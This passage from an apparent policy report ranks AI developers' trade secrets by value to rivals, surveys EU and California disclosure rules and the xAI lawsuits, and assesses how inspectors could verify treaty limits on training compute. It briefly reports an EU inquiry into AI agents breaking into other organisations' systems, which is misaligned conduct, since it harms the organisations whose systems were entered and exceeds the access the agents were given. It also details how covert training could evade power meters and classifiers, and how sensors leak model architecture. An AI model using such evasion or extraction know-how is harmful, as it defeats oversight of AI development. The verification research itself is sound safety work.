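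The restitution is a poor estimate of what the secrets were worth. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that Google suffered no actual loss. They cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started. A rival that already operated a large data centre could have compared Google's methods with its own and adopted the better ones. The case supports RAND's view that know-how is worth much less to someone who lacks the means to apply it, but it can't show how much a capable recipient would gain.

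xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned a recipient that certainly had the means. xAI alleged that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to its Grok chatbot, when they left for jobs at OpenAI. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case and barred xAI from bringing it again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she said that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to misappropriate secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

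The ruling, which didn't address what xAI's code was worth, shows that a developer may be unable to win compensation even when it knows which employee left, where he went and when he spoke to the competitor. A developer that lost secrets through an inspector would probably know less. A leak of know-how is therefore more damaging than its technical value alone would suggest, because the developer is unlikely to recover any of the loss.

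### The six secrets compared

Weights rank first because they are the only secret of the six that every kind of recipient could use directly. They also offer the highest immediate gain and are the most expensive to replace. However, a company that offered a stolen model to the public would risk exposure. Banerjee points out that the developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect service. The weights also lose much of their commercial value when a better model appears, which may take only months, so their lasting gain is limited unless the model can help with research or generate training data for its successor. Still, the developer can't undo the leak, and a dangerous model stays dangerous after it stops being competitive.

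The data mixture comes second. A rival could use it to train its next few models, with many architectures and on any make of chip, although the mixture alone gives it nothing to run. RAND's examples of valuable insights include methods of cleaning web text, and ways of generating artificial training material that change what a model is good at without changing its size. Developers find a good mixture by comparing many smaller models trained on different combinations, and a rival that knew the answer could skip most of those trials. The mixture used in post-training may be the more valuable part, because it includes the tasks on which the developer trains its model and the programs that score the attempts. These take specialist work to build and aren't available on the public web. A leaked list of sources could also give publishers evidence for a copyright claim.

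Training code is third. A rival could use good training code to get more work out of chips it already owns. If its chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed and better code raised this to 45%, it would gain 29% more useful computing. RAND's list of insights includes several methods of this kind, such as dividing a model's working data among many chips so that larger models fit in memory. The benefit would continue through later models, but only while the rival used similar hardware. Code written for Google's own chips, for example, would need substantial changes to run on Nvidia's. A competent rival also has working code already, so it would gain only the improvements over its own code, which could be small, and it would need engineers to find and adapt them.

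Hyperparameters may be the easiest secret to underestimate, because the list is short and the values look unremarkable. A poor learning rate can waste a large training run, so developers run small experiments first to prevent this. Fifty trials, each using 1% of the final run's compute, would together use half as much compute as the final run. A rival with the list could avoid much of that work. The values are most useful for training a similar model on similar data and may be wrong for a different one, so they become less valuable as designs change. The rules for choosing them last longer. A developer that knows how the best settings change as models grow can plan several generations of models. Chinchilla's finding about the best balance between model size and amount of data was of this general type. A company that had kept it secret could have outperformed rivals with the same number of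 chips.

Architecture ranks fifth, with a large range of uncertainty. Outsiders can learn part of a typical design from the product or from published weights, so leaking an ordinary detail would do fairly little harm. But architecture can also contain the most valuable ideas in the field. If the transformer had leaked from a company that meant to keep it secret, the company would have lost an advantage lasting years. A mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token, can likewise deliver better results for a given amount of computing. A developer with a comparable unpublished idea would be right to guard it as closely as its weights.

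The compute schedule ranks last for most recipients, although leaking it could do real harm for a short time. A rival that knew when a training run would finish could bring forward its own launch. If it knew that a developer needed 50,000 more chips by March, it could bid for the same supply or sign a contract with the data centre first. The developer might then lose customers or pay more for computing. A rival could not work out the schedule through its own research, but satellite images and building permits can reveal some of it. Knowing the schedule would not help improve later models, and most of its value disappears once the run has finished and the company has announced the result. An intelligence service could also use the dates and locations to learn where and when the most valuable weights will be, which would help it plan theft or sabotage.

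A leak of the entire training recipe would be worse than these rankings of individual secrets suggest, because each part makes the others easier to use. A rival with the data mixture, the matching hyperparameters and the code could repeat the developer's work without having to learn which combinations fail. For a company with enough chips, the full recipe would probably be worth more than the weights of any model already on sale. Secrets can also leak together. Banerjee expects an attacker who can steal the weights to have taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well.

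### How the order changes with the recipient

A rival with ample compute would value the data mixture most and the weights second. It can already train a competitive model, so it would gain more from using the mixture to improve its own models than from a competitor's model it couldn't openly sell. The weights would matter more if they belonged to an unreleased model well ahead of its own. Training code and hyperparameters would come third, because the rival has the hardware and staff to use them.

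For a state short of chips, weights clearly rank first because they let it skip the training run, the stage it would find hardest to carry out. It would still need chips for inference and might not have enough to serve a large population, but a military or intelligence agency could do useful work with fewer users. Architecture and hyperparameters would rise above training code, since a method that reduces the computing a model needs helps make up for missing hardware, while code designed for chips the state cannot buy is less useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this as a reason why insights matter in competition between great powers. The compute schedule would also rise in the ranking if the state were considering an attack.

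A criminal group would have little direct use for any secret except the weights. It could train the model further to remove its safeguards, then use it for fraud or for breaking into computers. But it would need to rent or steal the hardware to run a very large model. It could also download an open-weight model without stealing anything, so stolen weights would benefit it only to the extent that they did something open-weight models couldn't. It could sell the other secrets, mostly to companies and states able to use them.

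The table's overall order gives most importance to rival companies and states because an inspectorate would be most likely to expose secrets to them. Weights come first because they rank first for a state and second for a well-equipped rival.

| Place | Secret | Immediate gain | Lasting gain | Replacement cost | Loss of value | Confidence in the placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Very high | Low for most released models, high for one that speeds up research | Very high | Months, in commercial terms | High that they belong in the top two, medium that they are first |
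| 2 | Data mixture | Low | High | High | Slow to moderate | Medium, since developers disclose little about its effect |
| 3 | Training code | Moderate on similar chips | Moderate | High from scratch, lower for an established rival | Moderate, faster if hardware changes | Medium to low |
| 4 | Hyperparameters | Moderate for a similar model | Low for single values, high for the rules behind them | Moderate to high | Fast for values, slow for rules | Low, could change places with architecture |
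| 5 | Architecture | Low to moderate | Usually moderate, very high for a breakthrough | Varies widely | Fast once a model is public | Low, an unpublished breakthrough could come first |
| 6 | Compute schedule | Moderate | Almost none | Not reproducible, but partly observable | Very fast | High for companies, low for a hostile state |

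## What do developers already tell regulators and the public?

AI developers already make formal statements about their models to governments, and sometimes to the public. A company that tells one government its training compute to two significant figures will struggle to argue that no treaty body could safely receive the same number. However, some companies comply only because a regulator could fine them, and they may write as vaguely as the rules allow.

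The European Union has the most detailed written requirements. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, that sets out what a developer should record about each model.

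### The EU form, item by item

Developers fill in the form in advance but don't have to send it to any authority until the AI Office requests something from it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the task. Member states' regulators must go through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model get a smaller set of items without having to ask.

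| Item | AI Office | National regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion | The same range |
| Architecture | About 20 words | The same | The same |
| Main design features of the model, with reasons | About 100 words | The same | Nothing |
| Training process | About 400 words, plus 200 on the reasons for important choices | The same | Nothing |
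| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | The same | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | About 300 words | The same | The same |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
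| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Compute used for a sample inference task | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

The form's example of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP could stand for anything between 2.35 and 2.45 × 10^25, so it is within about 2% of the developer's measurement. National regulators get only the order of magnitude, which could be off by a factor of several. Hardware-days are the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, so the form's example of 4 × 10^5 hardware-days on Nvidia's A100 chip equals 9.6 million chip-hours.

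A treaty could copy this arrangement by giving precise figures to a small inspectorate and ranges to the member states. In the EU version, however, national regulators get the energy figure as precisely as the AI Office does. Someone who knew which chips the developer used could narrow down the training compute from that figure, so rounding the compute figure alone gives little protection.

The written answers reveal less than their length suggests. For architecture, the form's example is "a transformer architecture", and a rival would learn almost nothing from that. The recommended lengths for describing the training process and the handling of data add up to about 2,000 words, but the form calls for general descriptions. A developer would have good reason to keep the description of data cleaning especially general, since it also goes to companies building on the model, some of which may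 be competitors.

The form covers almost none of the most valuable secrets and has no field for the weights. The closest item is evidence of the model's authenticity. A developer that distributes its model as a file can supply a secure hash, which identifies the file without revealing its contents. A developer that offers the model only as an online service can supply a web address instead, which doesn't prove what weights the service is running.

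The developer describes its data mixture by giving broad categories of source, such as web crawling or user data, the total size, and a general description of subjects and languages. It doesn't have to give the proportions or the order. Training code appears on the form only in a list of extra material that the developer already makes available, so a company that keeps its code private has nothing to enter.

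Hyperparameters are a slightly less clear case, because the sample answer on the training process includes some of them. It gives the algorithm used to adjust the weights (Adam) and the number of passes over the data (one in pretraining and ten in a later stage). These are among the least revealing hyperparameters. The form doesn't require the learning rate, the batch size or the rules for choosing them.

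The training-time fields describe a finished run, by which time the compute schedule has lost most of its value as a secret. The EU also gets some advance notice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must report a model to the Commission once it knows that the model will be among the most advanced. The Commission then learns that a large run is planned or under way, but the developer doesn't have to disclose its chip bookings.

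### What the public learns about training data

EU law also requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. It states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources.

For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold range), or more than 10 trillion. The developer says only whether it has licensed data from publishers and other rights holders, and whether the licences cover text, images, audio or video. It can describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public knowledge.

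The requirements are stricter for material from the web. A developer must list the 10% of internet domains from which it took the most content, although small companies can list fewer. A rival could compare this list with its own and find sites it had missed, but it wouldn't learn how much text came from each site or how much remained after filtering.

The template also has a section on removing illegal material, but the Commission says this section does not cover data selection meant to make the model more capable, which protects one of the most valuable parts of the training recipe. However, a developer must name any other company's publicly available model that it used to generate training data. This could be the most uncomfortable disclosure in the template for a company accused of distilling a competitor's model.

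The AI Office can check that a developer has completed the summary correctly, but it won't go through individual works to see whether the developer used them. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Developers have until August 2027 to meet the requirement for models released before August 2025.

### Powers to demand more

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has three main powers, which Christoph describes as increasingly severe steps.

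Article 91 of the Act lets the Office demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send the model questions and receive answers) or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

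Under Article 92, a developer that fills in the form and keeps its code private may still have to open that code to an official or an outside expert. On this report's four levels of exposure, the form reveals only declared numbers and descriptions, while Article 92 could let a person read the secret itself. Access through an API is much less intrusive, because the evaluator sees only the model's answers.

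Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They must also secure the information and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. EU law therefore already allows a developer's secrets to reach a foreign government, though an ally could meet the conditions more easily than a rival.

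The Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

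In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. An inspectorate should expect the same problem, because a company that chooses what to volunteer will tend to leave some of an official's questions unanswered.

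All of these were requests for information. The power to examine source code appears not to have been used, so there is no evidence yet of how a developer would respond or how well the confidentiality rules would work. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

Few people would see the secrets. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A small staff limits how many people could leak something, but it also limits how much the Office can check. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the experts the Office appoints might well have worked for a developer or want to work for one.

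### xAI's case against California

One developer has gone to court over what it must disclose about its data mixture, which ranks second among the six secrets. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the material, how it cleaned the data and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems built for national security and available only to the federal government. A treaty with the same exemption would leave military models unchecked.

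On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It published a limited disclosure the next day. In January it sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods it uses to clean them. To qualify under California law, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must have tried to keep it secret. On value, xAI argued that a rival who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones it lacked. It gave the example of legal material. Every developer might think of using the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source could gain an advantage. On secrecy, it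 described confidentiality agreements, secure storage and rules that give employees access to a dataset only while they need it.

The company then made three constitutional claims. It argued that forced publication destroys a trade secret and so takes private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

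Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. The company had said that differences between developers' datasets matter, and also that many developers use overlapping data. It hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

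xAI came closer to winning on its free speech claim. The judge said the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For commercial speech, the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

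An inspectorate could borrow the judge's approach to trade secrets. It could require a developer that wants to withhold something to identify what in it is secret and explain why a competitor lacks it, instead of objecting to a whole category. That explanation would reveal part of the secret to whoever decides. Courts manage this problem with protective orders, and xAI's own motion cites one covering training data in a case against OpenAI.

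The takings argument could also come up again if the United States carried out a treaty through domestic law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, which helps xAI. A treaty duty announced before a developer began training would be easier to defend. Confidential declarations should also raise fewer free speech problems than AB 2013 does, since Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government.

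xAI appealed. In May it told the appeals court that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward and that this wasn't enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In September it added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California answered that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

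The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a ruling might not settle the constitutional questions.

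Lawyers who support California's training data law told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that applying the strictest First Amendment test could endanger disclosure laws in general, including New York's and Illinois's on AI safety. They thought xAI would probably lose. The same court recently blocked only part of another California disclosure law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but not, for now, indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk.

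OpenAI and Anthropic published AB 2013 summaries without suing. Sokhansanj sees this as a problem for xAI, because it suggests that a company can comply without giving up anything valuable. But OpenAI's summary lists only broad sources, such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. Any competitor could have guessed most of that. The companies have shown they can tolerate publishing a vague summary, but an inspector checking a training set for prohibited material would need far more detail.

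### Safety reports, early access and investors

Another California AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state leaves trade secrets out of its public reports too. SB 53 protects developers' trade secrets better than AB 2013 does, but readers can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary.

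In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for testing new AI models. Developers would give the US government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, which is more sensitive than sharing documents. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the White House intends to keep the framework secret.

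Because unreleased models are so valuable, this may be the strongest evidence of tolerance among US companies. But the terms are unpublished, so it is unclear whether officials receive the weights or only send questions to a model on the company's own computers, which would expose far less. The arrangement is also less voluntary than its name suggests. In the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before its wide release. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more.

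Chinese developers also report to their own government. Under interim measures issued in 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. If officials inspect a service, the company must provide technical help and explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep any business secrets they learn confidential. On paper, this requires more disclosure about methods than the EU form does, since the company may have to answer follow-up questions in person.

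US rules require companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about their material cash requirements under existing contracts, which can include commitments to buy computing capacity for years ahead. Rivals can get a rough idea of a developer's plans from a total in dollars, but they can't work out from it when a particular training run will start or finish.

### From a regulator to a rival's inspectors

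Some companies objected even to the EU's requirements. When Google agreed to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required. Meta had already published the weights of many of its models, so a company that releases weights can still resist documenting how it made them.

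Meta is still subject to the law despite refusing to sign the code, and Christoph expects companies that haven't signed to face more requests for information. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 3% of turnover and the loss of the European market, so they may comply even if they consider the disclosure harmful.

The EU's AI Office is already a foreign regulator for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted that it may demand exact parameter counts, token counts and training compute, which weakens any claim that such figures can never leave the United States. But the EU is an American ally, its courts can hear a developer's complaint, and it has few companies that could use the information to overtake the leading laboratories. A Chinese inspector in the United States, or an American inspector in China, would come from a country whose developers compete directly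 with those being inspected.

A government that joined a treaty could also compel its own developers to cooperate, as the EU does now, which makes their consent less important. The government might be harder to persuade. The US government won't show its own public how it tests unreleased models, and it is unlikely to let Chinese officials observe the process. The Chinese government could be equally reluctant to share what it learns from its own inspections.

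The EU's figures would make a reasonable first draft of a treaty declaration, because many developers already have to prepare them and rivals couldn't use them to copy a model. Negotiators would still have to decide who could read the figures and how precise they should be. They would also need a way to check them, because the EU form relies largely on developers to report honestly. A company that understates its training compute to the EU risks a fine, but under a treaty the same false figure could hide a prohibited model from a rival state.

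## What must an inspector see to check a limit on training compute?

An inspector can calculate the most compute a training run could have used by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the time they ran. The inspector needs to know the type of chip to find its peak speed, but doesn't need to see any code, data or weights.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each complete 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and all of them run for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Together they can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In a real run they would perform fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

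### Counting chips and hours

The chips in this example ran for 7.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming a figure like that by fitting electricity meters to the power unit that feeds each server and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Fairly crude meters would do, since they only have to show whether the chips were running.

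Inspectors also need to check the chips' peak speed, because a chipmaker could collude with a developer from the same country to understate it. They could compare the chips with others whose speed they know, or take a few apart and scan the circuits. They also have to decide which peak to use, since chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit. An inspector who doesn't know which format a developer used has to assume the faster one, which doubles the ceiling. The developer could lower the ceiling by declaring and proving the format it used, but that would reveal a detail of its training code.

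For a small developer, the ceiling may be enough to show compliance. Chips as fast as those in the example would need about 278,000 chip-hours at full speed to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A company that used fewer chip-hours in total can't have broken the limit, however good its code is, and has nothing more to explain. The draft would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of the example's chips would take about two years to reach the limit, but only a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins.

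An inspector can also use the ceiling to expose a declaration padded with fictitious work. The sample figures in the EU's documentation form illustrate this, though they don't have to describe the same model. With 16-bit numbers, the form's 4 × 10^5 hardware-days on the A100 allow at most 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half its sample training compute of 2.4 × 10^25.

### The price of a lower figure

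A frontier developer would probably find the ceiling too strict. If the inspectorate counted every chip-hour at peak speed, a developer with 40% utilisation could use only 40% of the compute that the treaty allowed.

One solution is to assume the same utilisation for everyone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how cloud providers could do this by combining the chip-hours they bill with a default utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, but training commonly reaches about 50%. A 50% default would lower the example's figure to 1.3 × 10^25 without new disclosure. However, a developer whose code reached 60% would perform a fifth more computation than the inspectorate assumed.

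To get credit for its actual utilisation of 40%, a developer would have to show how much useful work the chips did. The inspectorate could calculate this from the architecture, the amount of data and the training code, or measure it by rerunning part of the job. Either way, the files would have to go into an approved machine. The utilisation figure is also sensitive, because rivals could learn from it how efficient the training code is. In the example, using the actual figure would lower the compute estimate only from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25. A developer comfortably under the limit might sensibly accept the default and keep its files private.

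Chips that counted their own operations could make much of this disclosure unnecessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. The paper cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

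Even a perfect count of operations would include calculations that the training code repeats to avoid storing their results. A treaty could count these repeats towards the limit, which is simple but penalises a common way of saving memory. If it let developers subtract the repeats, they would have to reveal something about their code to justify the deduction.

A developer may also have to prove that it did nothing else with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the data centre keeps a register of its jobs, the inspectorate checks them, and the operator then argues that there are too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation.

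Uncertainty about utilisation can make an honest developer fail this test. Suppose the inspectorate assumes that good code reaches 50% utilisation. The declared run of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP then accounts for only 5.8 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. The other 1.4 million could support a hidden run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the draft treaty's limit, even though the developer only wrote slower code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate could help such developers become more efficient. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which the country supplying the expertise might dislike.

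### Records that cloud providers already keep

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it already logs how many chips the developer uses, of what type and for how long. An inspectorate could compare these logs with the developer's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a limit. The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data.

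A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government relied on the companies' own figures.

If a customer rents from several providers, no single provider's billing records will show the customer's total compute use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore says providers would probably need a platform for sharing information. It also describes the accounting as fairly invasive and suggests limiting it to heavy users in high-risk countries.

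A shared platform would put many developers' compute schedules in one place. Several large cloud companies also develop AI models, so a developer would have reason to object if its provider shared its usage with the others. Providers could reduce this risk by sending totals only to the inspectorate. Provider reports would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, so inspectors would have to count the compute used there themselves.

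### How much an electricity meter can prove

An early proposal, from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, was to measure the energy that reaches a data centre and convert it into an approximate number of FLOP. They warned that the estimate might be precise enough to catch only large violations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, have since worked out how imprecisely power draw measures computation. The energy a chip needs for an operation depends on the number format, the values involved, the location of the data on the chip and the chip's voltage. The same electricity can therefore power a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little, and a meter outside the chip can't show which.

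They measured these variations on A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power record would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could compute in its declared number format, which is possible because undeclared work might use a faster format. With the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that maximum.

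If the data centre in the example had the same margin, 5.9% of its capacity would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, still above the draft treaty's limit. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. But the team also found a workable schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity from a meter used alone. Electricity meters are much better at showing that chips were running than at measuring how much computation they did.

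### Telling training from other work

Power readings can also show what kind of work the chips were doing. Researchers use recordings of known jobs to build software called a workload classifier, which estimates what kind of job produced a new recording. If an inspectorate could confirm that a data centre only served customers, it could leave that site's chip-hours out of the developer's training total.

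*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) reports a test on a single Nvidia H200. The researchers clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and took 930 five-second recordings. The jobs covered 17 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power when it updates the weights.

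This method needs a probe on the chip's own power supply, and the test didn't show whether a classifier developed on one chip works on another. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested much more hardware by using readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and needed no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters.

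It wrongly flagged other work as training about 3% of the time. If that rate held in a data centre with 10,000 chips serving customers, around 300 would appear to be training at any moment, so an inspectorate would have to ignore brief alarms. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspectorate couldn't rely on them unless the chips had tamper-resistant reporting, which doesn't yet exist.

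An inspector who meters power where it enters the building doesn't need to put a probe on every chip or trust the operator's software. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

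All the power data in that study came from a simulation, partly because companies treat measurements of whole data centres as proprietary. This secrecy is limiting tests of a method that is meant to protect company secrets. The software also infers training from a rhythm in the power data, and some ordinary jobs, such as processing a large batch of questions, can produce a similar rhythm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach in November, using software that learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and caught all 188 episodes of training inserted into periods of declared inference, typically within three seconds.

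The software raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of purely declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but 10,000 chips with the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest and complete reference recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip sitting idle, the software signalled an alarm for almost all the idle time. Some other faults in the reference made the software miss training without warning, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording and regularly test the system with work they know to be training.

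In some of these studies, classifiers detected training less reliably when the experimenters disguised it. It would therefore be safer to use classifiers alongside chip-hour accounting than in place of it.

### What the sensors can leak

A sensor that detects training may also record things the developer wants to hide. A chip runs a network's layers in sequence, and different kinds of layer draw power in different patterns. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit such signals, describes an attack on a commercial reprogrammable chip. The attackers identified the types of layer from power and electromagnetic signals, estimated the layers' sizes from their timing and, for simpler models, counted the layers. Security researchers often call these sizes hyperparameters, but they are part of the architecture. The learning rate, which is also called a hyperparameter,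 would be harder to infer this way because changing it barely changes the work the chip has to do.

Counting layers is harder on AI chips, which do many things at once, but other researchers have recovered architectures from the magnetic signals of graphics chips. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text by tracking which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. A sensor in a data centre that serves customers could therefore expose the customers' secrets as well as the developer's.

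The weights appear much safer. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker with noise-free readings. The attacker needed 5,000 traces to make a working copy of an eight-layer image-recognition network, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. With realistic noise, extracting the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Recovering all the exact weights under realistic conditions remains unsolved even for these small networks. During training, the weights also change at every step, so an attacker can't keep measuring the same ones.

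Slower sampling removes much of the detail that these attacks use, and inspectors seem to lose little by it. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 95% accurate when they reduced the sampling rate from almost 10 million readings a second to about 38,000. The methods that use the chip's own readings or the building's meter need only one or two a second. A meter on the whole building also mixes the signals of thousands of chips, which makes it harder to study any one of them. But these experiments measured how well the methods detect training, so they don't establish a safe sampling rate. To find one, somebody would have to attack the slower recordings and see how much of the architecture they could recover.

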